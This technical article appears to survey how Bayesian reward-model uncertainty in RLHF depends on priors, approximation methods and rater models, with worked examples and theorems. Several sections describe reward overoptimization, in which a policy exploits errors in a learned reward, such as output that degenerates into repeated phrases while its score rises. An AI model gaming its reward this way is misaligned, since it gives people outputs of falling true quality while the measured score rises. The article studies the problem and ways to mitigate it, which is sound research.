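# How sensitive Bayesian reward uncertainty is to modeling assumptions

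## How a reward model comes to have an uncertainty, and what it is used for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Writing an ideal answer is slow, and for qualities such as tone there may be no single ideal answer, so developers usually show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use its scores to train the language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the reward as a latent utility, meaning that nobody observes it and the comparisons give only noisy evidence about it.

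A reward model can give an estimate of its own uncertainty with each score. That estimate depends partly on the comparisons in the training data and partly on assumptions the model's builders chose. How much it depends on each matters because some training methods use the estimate.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses y and y′ it assumes

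P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small "head" that outputs one number, the reward r. The pretrained part (the backbone) turns the prompt and response into a vector z, which has 4,096 entries for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. If the head is linear, then r = θᵀz, and training amounts to logistic regression on z − z′, the difference between the vectors for the two responses being compared. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change any prediction.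 The formula also has no term for who gave each label, so it treats the labels as if they all came from one person.

The language model in training is the policy, π. Its training objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, the model before this stage. The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales. A small β therefore lets the reward dominate. Developers can also skip training and use best-of-n sampling: draw n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. This moves the policy by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8.4 units for 12,500 samples.

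### Overoptimization

A toy case, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows how this can go wrong. A model gives three possible responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. Let the spurious score be 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others. The exact solution above then gives:

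| KL coefficient β | Share of the rare response | Mean learned reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimization helps because the learned reward ranks the two common responses correctly, but strong optimization moves most of the probability to the worst response. Overoptimization is the stage where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

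Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then declines. In their runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping, changing where training ended up on the curve but not the curve itself, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

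*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the end state, in which a reply about companies that give back to the community degenerates into strings like "quality and quality and quality". The reply's learned reward was 7.1 and its gold reward was −0.9.

A reply that resembles thousands of labeled responses and a reply that resembles none can both score 7.1, so the score alone doesn't reveal the difference. The usual training curves don't help either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward rises and the KL divergence stays within its limit, as intended, and the problem becomes visible only when somebody runs a separate evaluation. Optimizing an incorrect reward doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a learned reward that equals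 the true one plus a constant, which is wrong everywhere but harmless because it ranks responses correctly. The damage comes from errors concentrated on the responses that optimization favors.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves, in a simplified model, that the gain attainable from optimization grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the dataset and K is the KL budget. The same form closely fits the paper's experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling on the gain by only about a quarter. The result suggests setting the KL budget in proportion to log M. But a single budget restrains a well-supported improvement as much as an exploit, whereas an uncertainty for each response could in principle be used to distinguish the two.

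### Label noise and epistemic uncertainty

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. Because annotators disagree this often, some doubt about the next label would remain even if the reward function were known exactly. This doubt is called label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the reward function itself, and more comparisons can reduce it.

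*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, writes the split as an identity. With p for the probability that a candidate reward function assigns to a preference,

total variance of the label = variance of p across candidates + average of p(1 − p).

Suppose the overall prediction is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25. If every plausible reward function gives p = 0.5, all of that variance is noise. If half of them give 0.95 and half give 0.05, then 0.2025 of it is epistemic and only 0.0475 is noise. Asking another rater would be very informative in the second case but nearly useless in the first, and a single predicted probability cannot distinguish the two.

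The split between epistemic uncertainty and noise depends on the rater model. Under Bradley–Terry, each response has one fixed reward and only the rater's choice is random, so any spread in the reward counts as epistemic by assumption. *RewardUQ* also describes an alternative in which each response's reward is random, with its own variance. This flattens the logistic curve, and some of the spread then counts as noise.

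### Getting a standard deviation

The Bayesian linear head is the easiest construction to follow. It keeps the backbone frozen, so that z is a fixed description of each response, and treats only the head's weights θ as unknown. The steps are:

1. Choose a prior over θ, normally a Gaussian centered on zero with variance 1/λ in every direction. λ is the prior precision, and a larger λ means a tighter prior.
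2. Find the weights θ_MAP at which the posterior peaks. This is ordinary training with an added penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖².
3. Compute the curvature of the negative log posterior at that point: H = Σ w(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI. The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ belong to the preferred and rejected responses, and w = p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability for that comparison.
4. Replace the posterior with a Gaussian centered on θ_MAP with covariance H⁻¹. This is the Laplace approximation.
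5. For a new response with vector z, report a mean reward of θ_MAPᵀz and a standard deviation of √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Each comparison adds curvature only along its own difference z⁺ − z⁻. It adds the most when the model considers either response equally likely to be preferred, where w peaks at 1/4, and almost nothing when the model is nearly certain which is preferred. The λI term adds the same amount in every direction, including directions that no comparison covers.

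Implementation details also affect the size of the uncertainty. Training code often averages the loss over n comparisons instead of summing it, and a penalty coefficient of λ then corresponds to a prior precision of nλ. *RewardUQ*, like some earlier work, leaves out the weights w in practice because they change with every update of θ. Since w never exceeds 1/4, leaving them out makes the data's curvature at least four times as large and the standard deviation smaller for the same λ.

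Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, give practical reasons for treating only the head this way. H grows with the square of the number of weights, computing it takes a full pass over a growing dataset, and for a whole network it may not define a valid Gaussian. Their head has about 512 parameters, so H has about 260,000 entries. For all 70 million weights of their small model, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁵.

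Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to weights inside the network. They first train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds to them a trainable product of two thin matrices. They then apply the approximation to these adapter weights, again with a Gaussian prior of precision λ. The reward is no longer linear in the unknown weights, so they linearize it around θ_MAP. The standard deviation has the same form as before, with the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights in place of z. This allows the features to be uncertain too, whereas a linear head gives any two responses with the same z the same uncertainty, however different the texts.

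Ensembles replace the algebra with repetition. Train several reward models that differ in some random respect, then report the mean and standard deviation of their scores. The members can be:

- small heads on one frozen backbone, as in *RewardUQ* and much of the work on choosing comparisons
- separate LoRA adapters on one backbone
- full fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. Coste and colleagues train five, which differ in the random starting weights of the head and the order of the data
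- models with separate pretraining. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each of them five times

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predicted preferences, so members of an ensemble can settle on different constants. Their scores can then differ even when their predicted preferences are the same. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this makes the minimum or median of an ensemble meaningless. They add a small training penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)², the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the members towards a common zero.

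Dropout is the option that needs the least computation. It switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. Leaving it on afterwards and scoring a response several times produces a spread of scores that some researchers read as uncertainty. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that, at a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole dataset leaves this spread unchanged, whereas a posterior would narrow.

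### The prior inside an ensemble

An ordinary ensemble has no explicit prior, so something else must determine what its members predict where there are no data. Osband and colleagues observe that the initial weights serve both as a starting point for training and as a kind of prior. They give the example of an agent that has only ever seen rewards of zero. An ensemble trained on that history may learn to predict zero everywhere, so its members would agree even about places the agent has never visited. To prevent this, Osband and colleagues add a fixed random function to each member, which keeps the members' predictions different until training data bring them together.

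The correspondence with Bayes is exact in one special case, a linear model with Gaussian noise of variance s². Sampling anchor weights θ̃ from the prior, adding fresh noise to the labels, and minimizing the squared error plus λs²‖θ − θ̃‖² then gives a sample from the true posterior. The head ensembles in *RewardUQ* have a similar term, which pulls each head towards its own random starting weights. The spread of the starting weights therefore acts like the width of a prior, and the strength of the pull determines how much that width matters. For neural networks and yes-or-no labels, the correspondence is only approximate. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018), which calls the procedure "anchored ensembling", argues that the conditions for exactness partly hold.

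*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) gives a different reading for ensembles without such a pull. It shows that a deep ensemble is equivalent to exact Bayesian averaging under a prior made of point masses, one at each member's final weights. The argument assumes that every member fits the data as well as any weights could, so the data cannot favor one member over another and the posterior equals the prior. The result is partly a relabeling, since the "prior" itself comes from the data. On this reading, the disagreement among five members depends both on the data, which determine which weights fit best, and on the randomness of training, which determines which of those weights end up in the ensemble.

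The shared backbone is probably the strongest hidden assumption. Within each task and model size, the 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. Yet on summaries and on assistant replies, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses best out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed much more often. The models in an ensemble built on one backbone therefore tend to agree, and the ensemble's standard deviation is small whether or not their shared ranking is right.

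Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, suspected this cause when disagreement among the members of their ensemble correlated poorly with its errors. They conjecture a tradeoff in which fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but staying close also keeps the members alike.

### Penalizing uncertainty and seeking it out

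Uncertainty can be used cautiously, by subtracting a penalty from the reward, such as k times the standard deviation, so that the policy gains less from responses whose reward is uncertain. It can also be used for exploration, by sending those responses to raters. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for this in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 language models write candidate responses, an ensemble of small heads estimates each response's reward and uncertainty, and a selection rule picks one pair for a large language model, acting as the rater, to label. Some of the selection rules target uncertainty itself, while the two that the paper introduces favor pairs with a large plausible gap in quality. They report matching or beating fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labels.

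Both uses need epistemic uncertainty. One popular method picks the comparisons whose predicted probability is nearest 50%. Gleave and Irving found that it did no better than random choice. They think this is because the method doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from label noise, and so favors pairs on which people simply disagree.

Penalties and exploration need the uncertainty to be right in different places. A penalty needs it to be right on the responses that the policy moves towards during optimization, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Those responses are also a biased sample, because the policy moved towards them for their high learned reward. One confident error can be enough to mislead the policy, because optimization will move the policy towards it and no new label will correct it. Exploration needs the uncertainty to be right across the pool of pairs that a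 rater could be asked about. Mistakes there usually do less harm. Overstating the uncertainty wastes a label, but that label then corrects the estimate. Understating it is worse, because the system may never request the label that would correct it.

The uses of uncertainty also differ in how they depend on its scale. If every standard deviation doubles, a rule that queries the most uncertain pair makes the same choices as before, but a penalty of k standard deviations, with k fixed, doubles. Thompson sampling, which draws one reward function from the posterior and acts as if it were true, also changes because its draws spread more widely.

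### What the modeler assumes

Behind any of these standard deviations lie five choices:

- The prior. This covers its width and center and, for an ensemble, the starting weights, the pull towards them and the backbone.
- The rater model. Bradley–Terry fixes how a gap in reward translates into a probability of choice, and hence how much information each label carries. Liu and colleagues describe variants that give each annotator a separate reliability.
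- The posterior's shape. The Laplace approximation always produces a single symmetric hump. The real posterior may be lopsided or have several peaks.
- The number of rater groups. With one group assumed, two equal camps with opposite tastes look like pure label noise. More data only make the model surer of an average that neither camp holds.
- The approximation method. Examples are which layers count as uncertain, whether H keeps its weights, and how many members an ensemble has.

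Changing a modeling assumption can change the mean reward, the standard deviation or the final decision, and one can change without the others. For example, a linear head might have two independent directions. The comparisons give a curvature of 100 along the first, where the best-fitting weight is 1, and none along the second. Response A has features (1, 0) and response B has (1.5, 1), so B looks better but lies partly along the direction the comparisons don't cover. The system picks the response for which the mean reward minus k standard deviations is higher.

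| Prior precision λ | Mean of A, B | Standard deviation of A, B | Choice at k = 1 | Choice at k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99, 1.49 | 0.10, 1.01 | A | B |
| 10 | 0.91, 1.36 | 0.10, 0.35 | B | B |

Tightening the prior tenfold lowers both means by about 8% without changing their order. It reduces the standard deviation of B by almost two thirds but hardly changes that of A. At k = 1, this flips the decision to the unfamiliar response, so the tighter prior makes the "cautious" rule less cautious. At k = 0.1, the same change in the standard deviation doesn't affect the decision.

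At k = 0 the standard deviation has no effect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the same is true of policy training with a linear head, where averaging over the Laplace posterior gives the ordinary update. Uncertainty affects training only through a rule that uses it, and the direction of the effect depends on the rule. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses Bayesian principles to derive a rule that gives a response a higher effective reward when its reward is more uncertain.

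## Mathematical results: where preference data leave the prior in charge

More comparisons usually reduce a reward model's uncertainty, but they can't do so for some features of the reward. If two reward functions predict the same choices on every pair that raters might see, they have the same likelihood, so no number of labels can change their relative probability, a problem called partial identification.

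The consequence for Bayesian models is general, as Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, sets out. Split the unknowns into a part φ, which fixes the distribution of the data, and a remainder η, which has no effect on it. The likelihood then contains only φ, so

p(φ, η | data) ∝ p(data | φ) · p(φ) · p(η | φ).

For any given φ, the data do not change the distribution of η. Learning about φ can therefore shift beliefs about η only if the prior links the two. If the prior makes them independent, the posterior of η is the same as its prior. Gustafson's example is an HIV survey of 787 people, 36 of whom have no test result. If the prior on the share of positives among those 36 is uniform, the posterior is also uniform, whatever the other 751 results were.

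### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

In the Bradley–Terry model, the simplest unidentified quantity is a constant added to every reward. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that identifying every item's reward requires a constraint, such as making the rewards sum to zero, and a connected comparison graph, in which a chain of comparisons links any two items. If the graph splits into unconnected groups, each group has its own free constant.

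In RLHF, the two responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so the preference data leave one free constant per prompt. A reward model shares its weights across prompts, which ties these constants together to some extent. But *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that this sharing only gives meaningful comparisons between items or features that are connected by similar training comparisons. If raters only compare poems with poems and code with code, no label directly shows how a poem's score compares with a program's.

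The constant also inflates standard deviations. Suppose two responses have independent rewards with prior variance 1. Comparing the responses gives information only about the difference between their rewards, so the average of the two rewards keeps its prior variance of 1/2. Even when infinitely many comparisons have determined the difference exactly, each reward still has a standard deviation of 0.71.

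An unknown constant shared by all responses to a prompt shifts their mean rewards equally, but it doesn't increase their standard deviations equally, because standard deviations don't add. Suppose two responses have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 before including a shared constant with standard deviation 1. Their total standard deviations are √1.01 = 1.005 and √1.25 = 1.118, so an uncertainty penalty with k = 1 separates them by 0.11 instead of 0.40. Computing the uncertainty of the difference in reward between each response and a well-covered reference response removes the problem.

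### What each kind of feedback leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to a reward function leave each kind of feedback unchanged. In the sequential decision problems it covers, an agent moves between states and receives a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. A trajectory is a complete sequence of such transitions.

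One undetectable change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a complete trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If Φ is equal at all starting states, every trajectory's total shifts by the same constant, so comparisons between complete trajectories don't change. Another undetectable change is redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average.

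| Feedback, in unlimited quantity | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with Φ equal at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least all of the above, and the scale of the reward |
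| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | Exactly the above: the same shaping, unreachable transitions and the scale |
| The policy of a demonstrator who chooses better actions more often (Boltzmann-rational) | Any potential shaping; redistribution |
| The policy of a perfect demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Noisy comparisons carry more information than error-free ones. An error-free rater reveals only which trajectory is better. With logistic noise, each preference probability corresponds to one particular difference in reward between the two trajectories, so we can infer the size of that difference from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The scale of a learned reward therefore comes partly from the assumed rater model.

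*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how much inferred rewards depend on the rater model. In its model, raters have limited attention and lean towards a default answer, so the log-odds of a choice equal attention times the reward gap, plus a default term. If attention and default can differ from pair to pair, any reward vector can fit any set of choice probabilities. For example, a 73% preference (log-odds of 1) could come from a gap of 1 with full attention and no default, or from a gap of −2 with attention of 0.5 and a default of 2, in which case the raters mostly choose the worse response. Neither a prior nor more labels of the same kind can settle which is right. Bradley–Terry avoids this ambiguity by assuming full attention and no default. The next section covers what happens when that assumption is false.

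Ambiguity does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same behavior. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the feedback was gathered. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because choosing between risky actions requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and its average reward is 1. Demonstrations can't distinguish rewards of (1, 1) for the two states from (101, −99). In a new environment where the action always leads to A, it is worth 1 under the first and 101 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any feedback that can't detect this kind of redistribution, the learned reward can take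 any value wherever the dynamics have changed.

That theorem applies to demonstrations more than to comparisons, because comparisons can detect redistribution. It also requires a reward that depends on the state the agent arrives in. Skalse and colleagues make a simpler point that does cover comparisons. If the agent reaches very different states in the new environment, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. The same applies to a language model when its policy produces responses that no longer resemble those in the training pairs.

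### A direction the comparisons never vary

A variant of the earlier linear head with two feature directions makes this concrete. Here the curvature of 100 along the first direction comes from 400 comparisons. In each, the two responses differ by one unit along that direction and not at all along the second. Raters split evenly, so every comparison is a near-tie with the maximum weight of 0.25. The curvature matrix H is then diagonal, with entries

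400 × 0.25 + λ = 100 + λ and 0 + λ.

The standard deviation of a response with features (a, b) is √(a²/(100 + λ) + b²/λ):

| Features of the response | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.0995 | 0.100 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.141 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 1.005 | 10.0 |

Making the prior a hundred times less precise increases the posterior standard deviation by half a percent along the first direction and by a factor of ten along the second, because the posterior standard deviation along the second equals the prior's, 1/√λ. Collecting 1,600 comparisons of the same kind instead of 400 would halve the standard deviation along the first direction and leave it unchanged along the second.

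The two priors give the same mean rewards here and, for practical purposes, the same predictions on any pair like those in training, so a held-out test set from the same source can't show which λ is better. Yet with k = 1, a response at (1, 1) needs a mean reward 0.9 higher than one at (1, 0) to win when λ = 1, and 9.9 higher when λ = 0.01. Even a small drift in the unseen direction matters. At (1, 0.1), that direction accounts for half the variance when λ = 1 and 99% of it when λ = 0.01.

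The marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, is a standard way to choose λ, but in this example its preference comes entirely from the first direction. It is proportional to √(λ/(100 + λ)), so it favors λ = 1 by about ten to one. It does so because the best-fitting weight in the first direction is zero, and a tight prior puts less probability on large weights. This preference applies to the second direction only because the model gives both directions the same λ. If each direction had its own precision, the marginal likelihood would not depend on the second direction's precision.

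Gustafson's survey example can mislead in a similar way. It starts with equal prior weight on two models, one in which results are missing at random and one in which they may not be. The data raise the weight of the first to 0.79, although no data of this kind can test whether results are missing at random. The weight rises because the two priors happen to imply different things about how many results would be missing.

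### Separable data and the scale of the reward

In the example above, the prior affected the standard deviation but not the mean. It affects both when the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector θ ranks every training pair correctly. Multiplying such a θ by a constant c > 1 widens the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses in every pair by a factor of c, which moves the predicted probability of each observed preference closer to 1. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as c grows, so no finite θ maximizes it, and it sets no upper limit on the scale of the reward.

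Separation always occurs when the feature differences z⁺ − z⁻ are linearly independent. The proof is short:

1. Stack the n differences as the rows of a matrix D. Because the rows are independent, D has rank n.
2. Dθ can therefore equal any list of n numbers, including a list of ones.
3. The θ that achieves this gives the preferred response a lead of exactly 1 in every pair.

This result holds whichever responses the raters preferred, because reversing a label only changes the sign of one row and leaves the rows linearly independent. A linear head with 4,096 features can fit up to 4,096 linearly independent comparisons perfectly, even if the labels are random.

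Independence is sufficient for separability but not necessary. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recount Thomas Cover's classical result that large datasets with random labels are almost surely separable if they have fewer than two data points per feature. For 4,096 features, that threshold is about 8,200 pairs. They prove that, for Gaussian features, avoiding separation takes more points per feature when the labels depend on the features, and that the number needed grows without limit as the dependence strengthens. Noise in human preference labels weakens the dependence and so lowers the number needed. The datasets in *RewardUQ* have between 62,000 and 273,000 pairs, so a linear head probably can't separate them, but a network with millions of trainable adapter weights may be able to.

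Rare comparisons cause the same problem on a smaller scale, however large the dataset. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. With probability 0.27, the rater in that single comparison prefers the third response. The maximum-likelihood estimate then puts the third response infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained to maximize the learned reward converges on it. Fang and colleagues give the general condition for finite estimates, which dates from 1957: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must beat some item in the other, so an undefeated item has an infinite estimate.

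With a Gaussian prior the estimate is finite, but its size depends on λ. For one comparison with a feature difference of 1, the posterior peaks where λθ = σ(−θ):

| Prior precision λ | Estimated reward gap | Predicted preference | Standard deviation (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% | 4.9 |
| 0.0001 | 7.23 | 99.9% | 35 |

Every row has the same label, which shows that one response is probably better. Nearly everything else comes from the prior. Looser priors give larger standard deviations as well as larger means, so a penalty with k = 1 would catch this error, but one with k = 0.1 would not.

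The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, study the Cauchy distribution, a heavy-tailed prior that other statisticians had recommended as a default. They prove that if the sign of a single feature sorts all the labels correctly, the posterior mean of its weight doesn't exist. The likelihood levels off at a positive value for large weights, so the posterior keeps the prior's Cauchy tail, which is too heavy for a mean to exist. Even where the means exist, their simulations under separation produced extremely large weights. They recommend a prior with lighter tails, such as a normal distribution.

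Collecting more labels of the same kind can resolve separation, but not uncertainty along a direction the comparisons never vary. If four raters judge one pair and split three to one, the maximum-likelihood reward gap is log 3, or about 1.1, even without a prior. Until such disagreements appear, something other than the likelihood has to limit the scale, and in practice this is often early stopping. Zhu and colleagues note that reward models tend to get worse on test data after one pass through the training set. Stopping there acts like an implicit prior. Their method gradually replaces the hard labels with the model's predictions, so that it learns from frequent comparisons and largely ignores rare ones. This also keeps the scale finite, but it is another modeling choice.

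### Inputs that stay constant in training

Training data for deep networks can also leave some directions unvaried. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) use the example of handwritten digit images, whose corner pixels are always black and so have the value zero. They prove that if an input is zero in every training example, and its weight is independent of all the others under the prior, that weight's posterior equals its prior. The weight only multiplies zeros in training, so it does not affect the likelihood. The posterior is proportional to prior times likelihood, so the weight's prior, which is a separate factor, stays unchanged.

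The lemma also holds for any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in training, provided the prior on the first layer's weights is an independent, identical Gaussian for each weight. Rotating the inputs leaves this prior unchanged, so one can rotate them until the constant combination is a single coordinate and apply the lemma there. Ordinary training maximizes the posterior, which sets the weights on that coordinate to zero, so the prediction doesn't change if the coordinate later does. By contrast, a sample from the posterior has random weights there, which add noise to the prediction.

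The effect in their image experiments was large. They approximated the posterior closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method. On ordinary test photographs, a 20-layer Bayesian network was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the conventionally trained one, but under the strongest pixelation it scored 44% and the conventional one 69%. For a smaller network trained on digits, the Bayesian version scored 98.2% on clean images and the conventional version 98.5%, but under Gaussian noise the scores were 43% and 71%. A further test supports their explanation. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy but hardly affected the conventional one's. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

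The loss of accuracy does not carry over to a linear reward head. Izmailov and colleagues show that, in Bayesian linear regression, averaging over the posterior gives the same mean prediction as the single best-fitting model, and that with a zero-centered prior, a shift into an unseen direction does not change that mean. The shift changes only the uncertainty, which they describe as "highly affected". The Laplace approximation for a linear head behaves the same way, as does the linearized version for adapter weights. Averaging rewards over sampled networks would be exposed to the full loss of accuracy, though this work used small networks and did not test reward models.

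Preference data probably leave more directions unconstrained than image labels do. With a linear head, the data don't constrain the weight on a feature that is equal for the two responses in each pair, even if the feature varies across the dataset. For example, if both responses are always in the language of the prompt, language varies widely across prompts but cancels in every difference z⁺ − z⁻, so the comparisons contain no information about the value of switching languages. A policy that starts switching languages moves in a direction where the head's standard deviation is the prior's.

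An ensemble's behavior there depends on details of training. Along such a direction the preference loss has zero gradient, so only the regularizer can move the weights of a linear head:

- With no regularizer, each member keeps its random starting weight, and the ensemble's disagreement equals the spread of the starting weights.
- With ordinary weight decay, all the weights shrink towards zero, and given enough training the members agree.
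- With a pull towards each member's own starting point, as in *RewardUQ*, the starting spread remains.

The same data can therefore produce a large penalty or none. Izmailov and colleagues use the second case to explain why deep ensembles kept their accuracy on corrupted images, but it is a defect in a method that uses disagreement as a warning.

### Useful width and arbitrary width

A cautious method needs some uncertainty in unseen directions. The comparisons contain no information about those directions, so a model that reported a standard deviation of 0.1 there would be overconfident. In the two-direction example, both priors give (1, 1) a much larger standard deviation than (1, 0). However, the size of the larger one, 1 or 10, is arbitrary because it depends on the prior, and a penalty uses that size.

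When there are several unseen directions and the prior is equally wide in all of them, uncertainty about an unfamiliar response grows with how far the response moves along those directions in the backbone's coordinates. Dividing one feature by 10 has the same effect as making the prior on its weight 100 times more precise. The comparisons don't determine the units in which the backbone expresses a feature, so the ranking of two unfamiliar responses by uncertainty can depend on those units.

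In response to their finding, Izmailov and colleagues propose a data-aware prior called *EmpCov*. It gives the first layer's weights covariance cΣ + εI instead of equal variance in every direction, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, c sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. The prior is therefore wider in directions where the inputs vary, and has a variance of only ε in directions where they are constant. It uses the inputs but not the labels. EmpCov helped on most corruptions, for example raising a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits from 33% to 58%. It did not help when the training images contained a spurious cue that perfectly predicted the label, because the cue varied widely and so received a wide prior. This is a concern for reward models, which are often suspected of relying on features that vary but are irrelevant, such as length.

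A more basic objection to using *EmpCov* for an uncertainty penalty is that it protects predictions by assuming that whatever didn't vary in training doesn't matter, when the penalty is supposed to guard against the possibility that it does. In the two-direction example, computing Σ from the feature differences with c = 1 and ε = 0.0001 gives a standard deviation of 0.01 along the second direction. A response at (1, 1) then has a total standard deviation of 0.100, almost exactly the same as the familiar response at (1, 0), so the penalty no longer distinguishes them.

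More labels can largely remove the disagreement between priors if they cover the direction where the priors disagree. Adding 40 near-tied comparisons that differ by one unit along the second direction contributes a curvature of 10. The standard deviation there falls to 0.30 under λ = 1 and 0.32 under λ = 0.01, so a tenfold difference shrinks to about 5%. Under the data-aware prior it stays at 0.01 unless someone recomputes Σ, because a curvature of 10 is tiny relative to a prior precision of 10,000.

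## Theorems and experiments on a wrong model of the human rater

The results so far mostly concerned what comparisons don't determine about the reward when the rater model is correct. When the model is wrong, comparisons can make the learner confident in the wrong reward, and collecting more of them only increases that confidence.

### Where the posterior ends up

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove what happens to a posterior when no setting of the model matches the process behind the data. Let p₀ be the true distribution of the data and p_θ the model's distribution. As the dataset grows, the posterior concentrates on

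θ* = the θ that minimizes KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ).

θ* also gives the actual choices the highest average log-probability, so maximum likelihood converges to it too. The prior doesn't affect θ* as long as its density there is positive. The theorem requires θ* to be unique, so it doesn't cover directions that the comparisons never vary, where the prior still determines the posterior. In the other directions, as labels accumulate, the posterior depends less on the prior and more on the rater model.

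θ* may not be the reward people actually hold. Suppose a short response is truly better than a long one by 0.5, but raters habitually favor length, which adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the long response. They then choose it 62% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with no term for the habit treats this preference as a difference in reward. With 400 comparisons and a Gaussian prior of precision λ = 1 on the gap, the posterior puts the long response ahead by 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The true gap of −0.5 is almost ten posterior standard deviations from that estimate, though it was only half a prior standard deviation from the prior mean.

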